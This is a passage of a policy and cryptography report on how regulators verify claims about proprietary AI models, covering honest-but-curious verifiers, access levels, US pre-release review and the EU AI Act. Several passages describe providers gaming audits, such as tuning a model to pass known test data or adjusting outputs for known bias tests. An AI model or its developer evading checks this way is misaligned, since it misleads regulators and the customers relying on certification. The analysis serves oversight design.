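# Regulator access to proprietary AI models and data: threat models and verification methods

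## Regulators as honest-but-curious verifiers

Many AI rules depend on someone outside a company checking the company's claims about its model. This is difficult because the model is usually a trade secret. The company (the *provider*) must satisfy a *regulator*, a public authority with a duty or power to check the claims, but would prefer not to hand over the model or the data used to build it. The regulator may run the tests itself or leave them to an *evaluator*, a person or body that runs them for a regulator or under an agreement with the provider. Whoever checks the claims is the *verifier*.

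Much of the research on such checks concerns providers that cheat. But a verifier can also do harm while following every agreed step, by copying the model, losing it to thieves or using what it has learned for another purpose. Cryptographers have long studied a party that follows the rules but tries to learn all it can from what it receives. They call it *honest-but-curious*, or semi-honest, and have an exact definition of security against it.

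### A bank, a regulator and a 14-gigabyte file

A bank might use an AI model with 7 billion parameters to decide on loan applications. These parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model. The regulator only needs to know whether the model's error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher for one group of applicants than for another.

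*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) defines a group's *risk* as the probability that the model's answer for a member of that group is wrong, and the *fairness gap* as the largest difference in risk between any two groups. A model is ε-fair if its gap is below ε with a chosen level of confidence; for the bank, ε is 0.05. The regulator can only estimate the gap, by counting wrong answers in a sample. Suppose the model is wrong for 90 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 130 of 1,000 from the other. The estimated gap is 4 percentage points, under the limit, but the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a sample of that size cannot rule out a true gap above 5 points.

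The regulator needs only a yes-or-no answer, and the crudest way to get it is to take the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights is a file of about 14 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Copying the file doesn't change the original, so the bank may never find out that a second copy exists.

The weights are only one of the things an inspection can expose.

| Asset | In the bank's case | Whom a leak harms |
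|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 14 GB file | The bank, whose rivals get a finished model for nothing |
| Architecture | The number, size and arrangement of the model's layers | The bank, since a rival saves months of trial and error |
| Training data | Past loan files and repayment histories | The bank, which paid to assemble them, and the borrowers in them |
| Source code | The programs that train the model and run it | The bank, and its customers if attackers find a flaw |
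| Test results | Internal error rates and lists of known weaknesses | The bank's reputation and legal position; also anyone whom a fraudster cheats by using those weaknesses |
| Customers' records | Current applications, with incomes and debts | The customers |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add internal tools and security documentation to the list. They also point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets, trade-secret law limits what a company can share widely, and export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An inspector may therefore have a clear right to some items in the table but no right to others.

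The rows also overlap. Sharma and Chen (2020), in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, a survey of ways to train models on protected data, describe attacks that use crafted inputs to infer sensitive training data from an exposed model. If such an attack works on the bank's model, anyone who obtains leaked weights could also learn about its borrowers. Test results are a special case because the bank may want to withhold them from the regulator itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that deep audits can reveal poor performance and expose a developer to legal liability. A bank has good reason to keep its list of weaknesses from fraudsters, but the inspection would not serve its purpose if the regulator couldn't see that list.

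### What "safe from a curious regulator" means

Cryptographers classify the parties to a protocol by how they behave. An honest regulator runs the agreed test, records the answer and does not try to learn more. An honest-but-curious regulator runs the same test, but keeps every message it received and analyzes them to learn more. A malicious regulator may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending different questions, lying about its own data or stopping halfway.

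The standard definition of safety, which Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, sets out in a tutorial, fits on one line:

S(the regulator's own input, the agreed result) ≈ everything the regulator saw

The *simulator* S is an efficient algorithm. "Everything the regulator saw" means its input, its random choices and every message it received. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible chance of success. The protocol is safe if such an S exists.

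An inspection reveals nothing beyond its result if the regulator could have forged a convincing record of it without contacting the bank. The regulator would start with only its own list of test applicants and the result, that the gap is below 5 points. From these it would forge a complete record, including every message the bank would have sent. If no efficient test can distinguish the forgery from a real record, the regulator's analysts can learn nothing from the real messages that they couldn't have learned from the forged ones, which were produced without access to the model.

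The simulator can forge messages that depend on a secret without knowing the secret. In Lindell's first example, which is encryption, it encrypts a string of zeroes of the same length as the secret text. If the encryption is good, nobody without the key can tell the difference. Proofs for larger protocols work similarly. The simulator produces fake messages, and the proof shows that anyone who could tell them from real ones could also break the underlying encryption. When the result is random, as with a random sample from the provider's records, the fake messages must also fit the result that both parties actually received.

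Lindell calls the semi-honest adversary very weak, because a party that merely chooses its random numbers non-randomly may be able to break some protocols completely. He thinks the model can suffice where the parties essentially trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their input exists elsewhere. This roughly describes a bank and its supervisor. The model also covers theft from an entirely honest regulator. A thief who later copies the regulator's files gets what the regulator saw, but if the regulator could have generated all of it from the result alone, the thief learns only the result.

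### What the definition leaves out

The protocol does not protect the result. A bare "yes" reveals one bit, but regulators usually want more. Suppose the protocol returns exact error rates, and the regulator runs it twice, adding one applicant to the first group the second time. If the count of errors goes from 90 in 1,000 to 91 in 1,001, the model was wrong about that applicant. The regulator knows whether the person repaid, so it can work out what the bank's model decided. If the protocol returns every individual decision, the regulator could collect enough of them to train an imitation of the model. Even a perfect proof of security does not rule out either leak, because the regulator infers this information from the agreed result.

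*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) compares input and output privacy to sending a letter. *Input privacy* is the envelope, which keeps outsiders from reading the letter on its way. *Output privacy* is the writer's decision to leave sensitive things out of the letter. The simulation definition provides only input privacy, so someone still has to decide what the output should reveal. For the bank, that means deciding whether the regulator gets a yes, two percentages or a spreadsheet.

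A regulator that chooses its questions to extract secrets falls outside the honest-but-curious assumption. Lindell's semi-honest party uses its actual input, while a malicious one can substitute any other. Sharma and Chen describe more active adversaries, who insert crafted records or run the computation on one person's data to learn about that person. The two overlapping tests above are an attack of this kind if the regulator designed them to isolate an applicant, but they are innocent if a clerk found a missing file and reran the test. The bank cannot tell these cases apart, so an agreement that merely permits the regulator to test the model gives little support for the assumption. Fixing the test data in advance, limiting the number of runs and rounding the result all leave less room for such probing, but they also make it somewhat harder for a regulator to ask a legitimate follow-up question.

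### From learning to misuse

The cryptographic definition covers what the regulator learns, but not how it later uses the information it was meant to learn. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) calls this the *copy problem*. Whoever receives information also gains control over its use, and only legal or social sanctions can then deter misuse. Technical methods reduce how much information is handed over, while law governs what happens to it afterwards. A country can appoint a body to oversee the regulator, but that body then needs oversight too, which the same paper calls the *recursive oversight problem*.

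What a regulator has learned can go astray by four routes, and they call for different remedies.

The state may use the material for another purpose. A banking supervisor with the credit model and its training records could pass them to a tax office looking for undeclared income, to the police, or to a ministry that wants a domestic lender to catch up with a foreign one. This requires no security breach, and the officials who share the material may believe they are doing their job. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to specify permitted uses and the consequences of misuse. Such terms should work reasonably well against a private evaluator, but they offer less protection against a government, which can change them by statute.

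Regulatory staff can also expose secrets, either by leaking them on purpose or by changing employer. An expert who leaves the regulator for a rival bank can bring valuable knowledge of what worked without taking any documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, though they concede that the pool of experts is small and that a long ban could be prohibitive. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is a fair point about the size of the risk, but the regulator's staff add to the risk from the bank's own employees. They may also have seen several banks' models and can compare them, which an employee of a single bank cannot do.

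Thieves could steal the file from the regulator's systems even if everyone who works there is loyal. Giving the regulator a copy creates a second target, and the bank doesn't control how it is secured. A supervisor that collects models from twenty banks is a more attractive target than any one of them. American financial regulators have a record of security lapses, and the risk grows with the amount of material the regulator keeps.

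The last route is disclosure under public-records law, which lets outsiders request documents held by a government agency. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency, and then a court, decides whether the exemption applies. In a 2026 dispute, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, then sued to enforce its request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, including the seven-page framework itself. The government withheld them despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September,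 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The case is a weak warning to providers because the documents described in the index are the government's own papers, such as the framework and a draft executive order, and none of them was released. It does show that a government agency made the decision, not an AI company. Similarly, a bank whose test results are in a supervisor's archive depends on the supervisor to argue for secrecy on its behalf.

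### Why the provider is the one expected to cheat

Research on checking hidden models usually assumes a malicious provider and an honest-but-curious regulator. Segal and colleagues explicitly assume that the company may deviate from the protocol in any way to get an unfair model certified, while the regulator follows the protocol but may try to learn about the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions.

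A provider profits directly from passing an audit it should fail. Luck and colleagues show that a provider that knew the test data in advance could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy on that data, using a model that scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. A good protocol therefore has to hide the regulator's test data as well as the provider's secrets. The regulator has no such obvious incentive to break its own procedure. It works under published rules, must be able to defend its findings, and will need the bank's cooperation again next year.

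Researchers also assume an honest-but-curious verifier partly for convenience. Luck and colleagues say they chose a curious auditor for simplicity, since it let them prove secrecy from the weakest possible assumption. They say the same argument protects the provider from a malicious auditor if the proof system is stronger, so a cautious provider in their setting could fairly easily stop assuming that the auditor follows the protocol. For joint computation in general, protecting against malicious parties was long much harder. Aumann and Lindell (2010) wrote in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that very few truly efficient protocols existed for this.

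They proposed something in between. A *covert* adversary is willing to cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught, and Aumann and Lindell think this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings. Their protocols do not make cheating impossible. They guarantee that an attempt comes to light with at least a set probability, the *deterrence factor*. In their general protocol for two parties, one side prepares ℓ encrypted copies of the computation and the other opens all but one of them to check. Somebody who tampers with a single copy escapes if that copy happens to be the unopened one, which has a chance of 1 in ℓ. A second safeguard splits each bit of input into m random pieces. The deterrence factor is then

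(1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ and m both equal to 3, this gives 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. With both equal to 10, it is about nine tenths. Even one half may be enough to deter a regulator that would like to see more than it should but fears a scandal. However, detection deters only if it leads to punishment, and a bank that catches its supervisor probing has to complain about a state body to the state itself.

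In some settings the usual pairing is wrong. The clearest case is a regulator that wants the secret itself, perhaps because the same government owns a competing bank. Another is a verifier that is a foreign state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with treaties under which one country checks another's AI development, and neither side can count on the other's good faith. Even the records that such checks rely on are a worry, because storing users' data so that a verifier can later confirm what a country's models did creates a new collection of secrets.

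A regulator may also be too friendly to the provider and pass a model that should fail. The model and data stay secret in that case, but the bank's customers, who relied on the certificate, are harmed. The framework of Segal and colleagues partly addresses this by allowing many regulators and letting customers choose among them or run the test themselves. Verifiers can also share what they know with each other. Sharma and Chen note that protocols with two outside servers often assume that the two do not collude, and that collusion exposes the data and the model directly. That assumption is hard to justify when two authorities of the same government each hold half of a secret.

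### How much the regulator gets to see

A regulator can examine a model without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues define four kinds of access. *Black-box access* means sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word. *White-box access* is full access to the weights, the architecture and the *activations* (the intermediate values that the model computes). *Outside-the-box access* covers the source code, training data, internal test results, and the staff who can explain them.

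Of the four, only white-box access allows the regulator to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, *de facto white-box access*, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the model through an interface that never releases the weights. The weights are still hard to protect, though. They say a small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, but other quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, might let somebody reconstruct the weights. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access generally brings an auditor with enough resources closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

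With black-box access, the regulator can test the bank's 5-point question by submitting applicants whose outcomes it knows and counting the errors. Casper and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be enough. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the outputs for just those cases. Regulators therefore have grounds to ask for more access, but each step closer to the model gives them more that they could misuse. Outside-the-box access carries a separate risk because it can expose every borrower in the training data even if the weights are never shared.

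Cryptography and special hardware offer ways for the regulator to check more without getting more access to the model or data. A *commitment* is a short string that fixes a hidden file without revealing anything about it, so the bank cannot swap its model after the test. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the regulator that a statement about the hidden model is true and reveals nothing else. *Secure computation* lets the bank and the regulator compute a joint result, such as the fairness gap, without showing each other their inputs. A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off area of a chip whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design for running safety tests inside enclaves. The weights and test data stay confidential, and a signed report includes digital fingerprints of the model and the code. Signed reports and zero-knowledge proofs are forms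 of *cryptographic attestation*, evidence that lets a verifier check a claim about something it cannot see.

Such different arrangements can be compared by what the regulator sees, what it could do with that access, and whom each side must trust. If the bank hands over its 14 GB file and the code to run it, the regulator sees the whole model and can copy it, run it without limit, and lose it by any of the four routes. The bank has to trust the regulator's staff, its computer security, its lawyers and every later government. The regulator has to trust that the bank has handed over the model it actually uses to decide on loans, because studying the file cannot settle that.

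## United States: trading code and pre-release review of AI models

American officials argued about access to valuable software well before they began testing AI models. In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the US futures markets, proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT), a set of rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The rules dealt mostly with risk controls, but one provision would have let officials read the firms' source code without a subpoena. Like the bank's credit model, a trading algorithm may be the most valuable thing a firm owns, and a rival with a copy could start using it at once.

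### Source code without a subpoena

Under the 2015 proposal, each firm had to keep its code in a repository and record who made each material change, when, and why. The repository fell under the CFTC's general rule on books and records. A LexBlog commentary pointed out that this rule lets any representative of the Commission or the Justice Department inspect the records, and that firms must produce them promptly on request.

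The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and 19 more after a public roundtable in June 2016. It summarized the arguments in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the source-code provisions the most important part of the rule. It argued that officials needed the code to investigate market disruptions after they happened, and that nobody could reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Another supporter thought regulators had a duty to inspect code that had damaged or could damage the markets.

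Many firms objected that officials should have to get a subpoena before seeing their code. Others feared that hackers would steal code from government servers, or doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand it. Several commenters said that code alone would not explain a trading fault, because investigators would need logs showing what the system had done. The CFTC responded to this last point by adding log files to the records that firms had to keep.

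The revised rule required about 120 firms to keep code, change records and logs for five years. CFTC staff could no longer request them under the general inspection rule and instead needed a subpoena or a *special call*, a formal demand that the commissioners had to approve. The CFTC said it had never meant to collect everyone's code routinely. But its broad definition of source code included the configuration files and parameters used in trading, so it would presumably have covered the weights of any neural network a firm traded with.

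The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, with J. Christopher Giancarlo dissenting, as reported in WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) accepted that the CFTC could already obtain source code by subpoena. But someone who receives a subpoena can contest its scope, timing and manner, or claim a legal privilege, before handing anything over. He objected that a special call added a step inside the agency but gave the owner no such chance. It was also no faster, since both routes required a Commission vote.

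One defender of the revision, quoted in Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*, reasonably replied that staff normally needed neither a subpoena nor the commissioners' approval to see any record a firm had to keep. Compared with those records, source code would have had unusually strong protection under the revision.

Giancarlo's other complaint is closer to the honest-but-curious problem. The market-oversight staff, who would issue the special call, could have passed the code to their colleagues in enforcement without breaking the rule. The enforcement staff would then have had code for which they otherwise needed a subpoena. Giancarlo suggested that officials read code only on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards. The proposed rule included none of these limits.

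The CFTC withdrew the whole of its proposed Regulation Automated Trading by three votes to two in June 2020. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority also rejected compelling firms to hand over source code or other intellectual property without a subpoena. The agency can still subpoena trading code, but the precedent shows how strongly an industry will resist when firms cannot object before handing over their code.

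### What went wrong with other secrets

Recent examples supported Giancarlo's worry about security. A week before his dissent, the public learned that a retiring employee of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives without permission. When the agency contacted him, he could not find the drives. Either drive could have held the bank's 14 GB file, and the OCC could well be the regulator asking about the credit model, since it supervises national banks.

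A former CFTC commissioner, writing in Markets Media, recalled that hackers had broken into the agency during his time there. Separately, researchers working with the agency's economist had improperly released sensitive information, so the inspector general investigated.

Two other cases show more exactly how people profit from confidential filings. The first began in 2016 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose EDGAR system receives listed companies' reports. According to charges the SEC brought in January 2019, a hacker got into EDGAR's test filings, which companies can send before their official ones. Some contained real, unpublished results. Traders used these results ahead of 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but told the public only in September 2017, after learning that someone might have traded on the stolen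 information.

In the second case, Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was authorized to look up the progress of drug applications as part of his job. The SEC charged in 2011 that he had used accounts in other people's names to trade ahead of 27 announcements about drug decisions, gaining more than $3.6 million in profits and avoided losses. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

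Liang is nearly a standard example of a curious insider. He read records that his employer allowed him to read, so encryption would not have stopped him. He also never had to tell a rival company what was in a drug. An official who knows that a company's new AI model is about to fail a government review has the same kind of information, even without access to the model's weights.

These cases show that the danger is real, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs. Federal agencies handle a great many confidential filings, and nobody concluded from the Liang case that the FDA should stop reading drug applications. The EDGAR case supports the narrower lesson that a regulator should avoid holding real secrets where dummy data would do. Companies needed the test system only to check that their filings would go through.

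### Access to AI models before release

The government began testing unreleased AI models by agreement with their developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced the first two agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after their public release.

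In May 2026, CAISI also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. This access is sensitive even if the weights stay with the company, because someone who stole a tester's login could get help that the public version's safeguards would block.

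The results also reach people outside CAISI. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement describes access to models but does not mention weights, and a company can provide access through an interface without sending the weights.

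President Trump broadened the arrangement on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing *covered frontier models*, meaning models with advanced abilities in hacking and cyber defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, and they may receive the model well before the public does.

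Like the CAISI agreements, the order does not specify the technical form of access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attacks staged to find a model's weaknesses. The answers would give the government outside-the-box access in addition to whatever access it has to the model itself.

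The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory license. But ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes this nineteen-day shutdown and a two-week period in which OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in its title.

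That description is fair about the incentives. A company that declines a voluntary review now knows that the government can take its product off the market by other means. This power also weakens the company's position in negotiations over who may see the model and what they may do with it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode might affect industry compliance.

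### The reviewer is also a customer

The agencies that review frontier AI models would also like to use them, whereas a banking supervisor has little use for a credit model of its own. Three days after the executive order, the president issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the agencies concerned to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The executive order calls for wider access to cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate, for federal agencies, local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

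The roles overlap most at the NSA. Its director designates the covered models, and the same presidential memorandum directs the agency to work with AI companies on securing their data centers and technology. The Congressional Research Service expects reviewers to test models for both offensive and defensive uses. A test that shows a model can break into a network also shows an intelligence agency a tool it might want.

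This overlap has benefits. An agency that defends government networks knows which weaknesses matter, and early access lets it prepare before attackers get the same abilities. It can also judge a product better before buying it. But the overlap also creates risks for the developer. A reviewer who finds an especially effective way of using a model could report it to the company so that it can add a safeguard, or could instead pass it to colleagues who would prefer no safeguard. Reviewers who test several companies' models can also tell procurement officials which is best, perhaps using material that a company supplied only for a safety test.

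The order addresses some of these risks by making access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of the ways a secret can leak or be misused. Limits on use are particularly important because they could stop one office from reusing what another learned. How much protection the order provides depends on the specific requirements.

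### The case for letting officials look

The argument for government access is that relying on what companies say about their own products is a weak alternative, so it doesn't require much faith in officials. Better Markets made this argument about trading algorithms. It is at least as strong for an AI model whose dangerous abilities might not show up in ordinary use, because the harm may already have happened by the time outsiders can study the effects.

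Unlike companies, government testers can also compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of how foreign states attack networks, and they can test several developers' models in the same way. The Congressional Research Service thinks a review window could help detect vulnerabilities and possible abuses earlier. If officials find that a new model can break widely used software, a few weeks' warning lets the software's makers repair it before the model is released. The executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

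Some evidence suggests that testing helps. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, found problems in their systems. The claim comes from the testing body itself, but both companies also described the improvements in their own posts.

Even De Mooy, a critic of the present system, concedes that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with civilian and military uses for decades. For those who favor such review, the 2026 framework may be too weak because developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that narrow criteria or too short a review could also leave gaps.

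The first argument against review is the security lapses, and reviewing models on a large scale would make another lapse more damaging. The Congressional Research Service notes that concentrating model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Giancarlo also worried that other countries would follow the American example. He argued that if American officials could demand source code, they would be poorly placed to object when China demanded it from American companies. The same problem applies to AI models, and a developer that sells worldwide could end up disclosing the same confidential information to a dozen governments.

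Most of these objections concern the terms on which officials get access. A narrow test at the company's premises, with a result that only a few people see, would keep much of the benefit and remove much of the risk. Opponents of Regulation AT and supporters of AI review could probably agree on such a test, but they would disagree about whether a company should be able to delay it in court. A subpoena gives the owner time to object, whereas a thirty-day review of a model that can attack hospitals leaves little time for a legal challenge.

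### A protocol that outsiders cannot read

The label "honest-but-curious" is meaningful only if the parties know which protocol they agreed to. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its framework by the August 1, 2026 deadline but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the text when it answered Protect Democracy's public-records lawsuit at the end of October.

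An earlier release in that case had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out, apart from the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny, for the framework the government relied on exemptions for classified material, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations. None of these is the exemption for companies' trade secrets.

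The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, partly because secrecy favors the companies that saw the preview. A large developer that has read the terms may be able to notice when officials break them, while a smaller one has to decide whether to hand over a model under rules it hasn't seen.

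Secrecy also makes it hard to say what would count as misuse. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents officials from sharing models with foreign governments. If the text allows this, an official who passes a model to an ally has followed the protocol. The cryptographic definition also depends on what the parties agree to, so it gives a developer little protection if the agreed result is "whatever the government considers useful". The executive order does not guarantee that developers will learn the outcome, since officials share their assessments with them only "as appropriate".

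There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A company that knows them can train its model to pass, as experiments by Luck and colleagues demonstrated, and detailed cyber tests could help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who may see a model, how long they may keep it and what they may do with it. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government published the technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same split for AI, with a fixed time limit, written reasons for each decision, and release by default when the time runs out.

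Publishing the outcomes would also help, but De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also expects avoidable mistakes, a claim that is easier to accept because it doesn't assume bad intentions.

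### What the law protects

The main general safeguard is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing confidential business information they receive through their work. The CFTC relied on it in 2016, noting that offenders face fines, dismissal and imprisonment. It also cited a section of its governing statute that bars the release of trade secrets, and a rule that binds both current and former employees. Its staff receive annual training on these duties and further guidance before they leave the agency.

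Giancarlo was not reassured, because all of those protections already existed when the lapses occurred. The Trade Secrets Act has other limits. It prohibits only disclosures that the law does not authorize, so a later statute can permit them. It also leaves an agency's own use of a secret largely unrestricted, and its enforcement depends on prosecutors who work for the same government as the agency. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the act itself, though it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

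The public-records exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information adds a second layer of protection, but only for material an agency obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Weights and training data would almost certainly meet that test.

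The exemption covers the government's own findings less clearly. If officials run a model and record that it failed, the company didn't supply that finding, so the exemption protects it only to the extent that it would reveal something the company did supply. The agency can decide whether to cite another exemption, such as the one for classified material. Congress added an exemption for financial supervisors' reports on banks, so a report on the credit model would have firmer protection than a report on a chatbot.

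A company may also have a claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency as property. The government might have to pay for disclosing the data or using them to assess a rival's product if the law had guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted them, but not if the law had warned the company of such uses. An AI developer's claim could therefore depend on the exact wording of a framework that the public can't read. The executive order states, as such orders usually do, that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. Its confidentiality requirements are instructions to officials, and a developer would need a separate contract or statute to enforce them.

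### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give AI review a firmer legal basis, and they differ in how much they would let the government collect. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let it collect the most. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, provide source code, training data and weights. This is close to the worst case for a provider, in which the regulator can hold everything needed to run or rebuild the model.

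Three later proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to a December 2026 survey in the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block individual models it finds dangerous but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

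| Proposal | What the government could require | What this means for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and weights on request | The government may end up with its own copy |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside the company | Testing can take place where the model already is |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A developer that withholds information may be unable to sell its model |
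| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Exposure depends on what the evaluators ask for |

The location of the test may matter more than the regulator's formal powers. Evaluators working inside a company can learn and remember a great deal, but they need not take away a file that someone could later steal from a government server. Giancarlo proposed a similar arrangement in 2016, with source code read on the owner's premises. But a power to block a release can lead to wide disclosure even if the bill never mentions weights, because a developer waiting for approval will find it hard to refuse a request.

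None of the proposals was law by early December 2026, and those aimed at frontier models would probably miss the bank. De Mooy notes that one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. If the bank's model had 7 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

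6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²³

or less than one hundredth of the threshold. The White House framework, with its focus on hacking, would not cover a credit model either.

### What this means for the bank

Examiners can still inspect the bank, because they have long had a statutory power to look into all of a national bank's affairs. They do not need a subpoena, whereas a trading firm can insist on one. To answer the 5-point question, an examiner could ask for error rates, test the model on the bank's computers, or request the loan files and the model itself. If the bank licenses its model from a software company, the request may also cover that company's secrets. The CFTC faced this problem when it proposed to make trading firms responsible for producing their suppliers' code, and suppliers said they would not hand it over.

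Where the material ends up mostly determines what the examiner could do with it. Error rates in a confidential report could embarrass the bank, and someone could copy a model stored on the OCC's systems onto a thumb drive. The bank has to trust the agency's staff and security, and trust prosecutors and courts to act after a leak. The examiner has to trust that the bank tested the model it actually uses, which is easier to check by visiting the bank than by taking a copy away.

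A frontier developer in the White House program exposes an unreleased model, possibly without its safeguards, to agencies that may want to use it themselves. The developer must trust them to keep review separate from intelligence work and purchasing, under terms that outsiders cannot inspect. The agencies must trust that the developer submitted its most capable version and won't change it materially before release.

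## European Union: powers to demand datasets, source code and model access

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has two sets of rules for inspecting AI. National *market surveillance authorities*, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, oversee *high-risk* AI systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or deciding who gets credit. The European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees *general-purpose AI models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

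### Documents, datasets, then source code

Article 21 of the *EU AI Act* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give an authority, on reasoned request, all the documentation needed to show that the system complies. The provider must also hand over any automatically generated logs that it controls.

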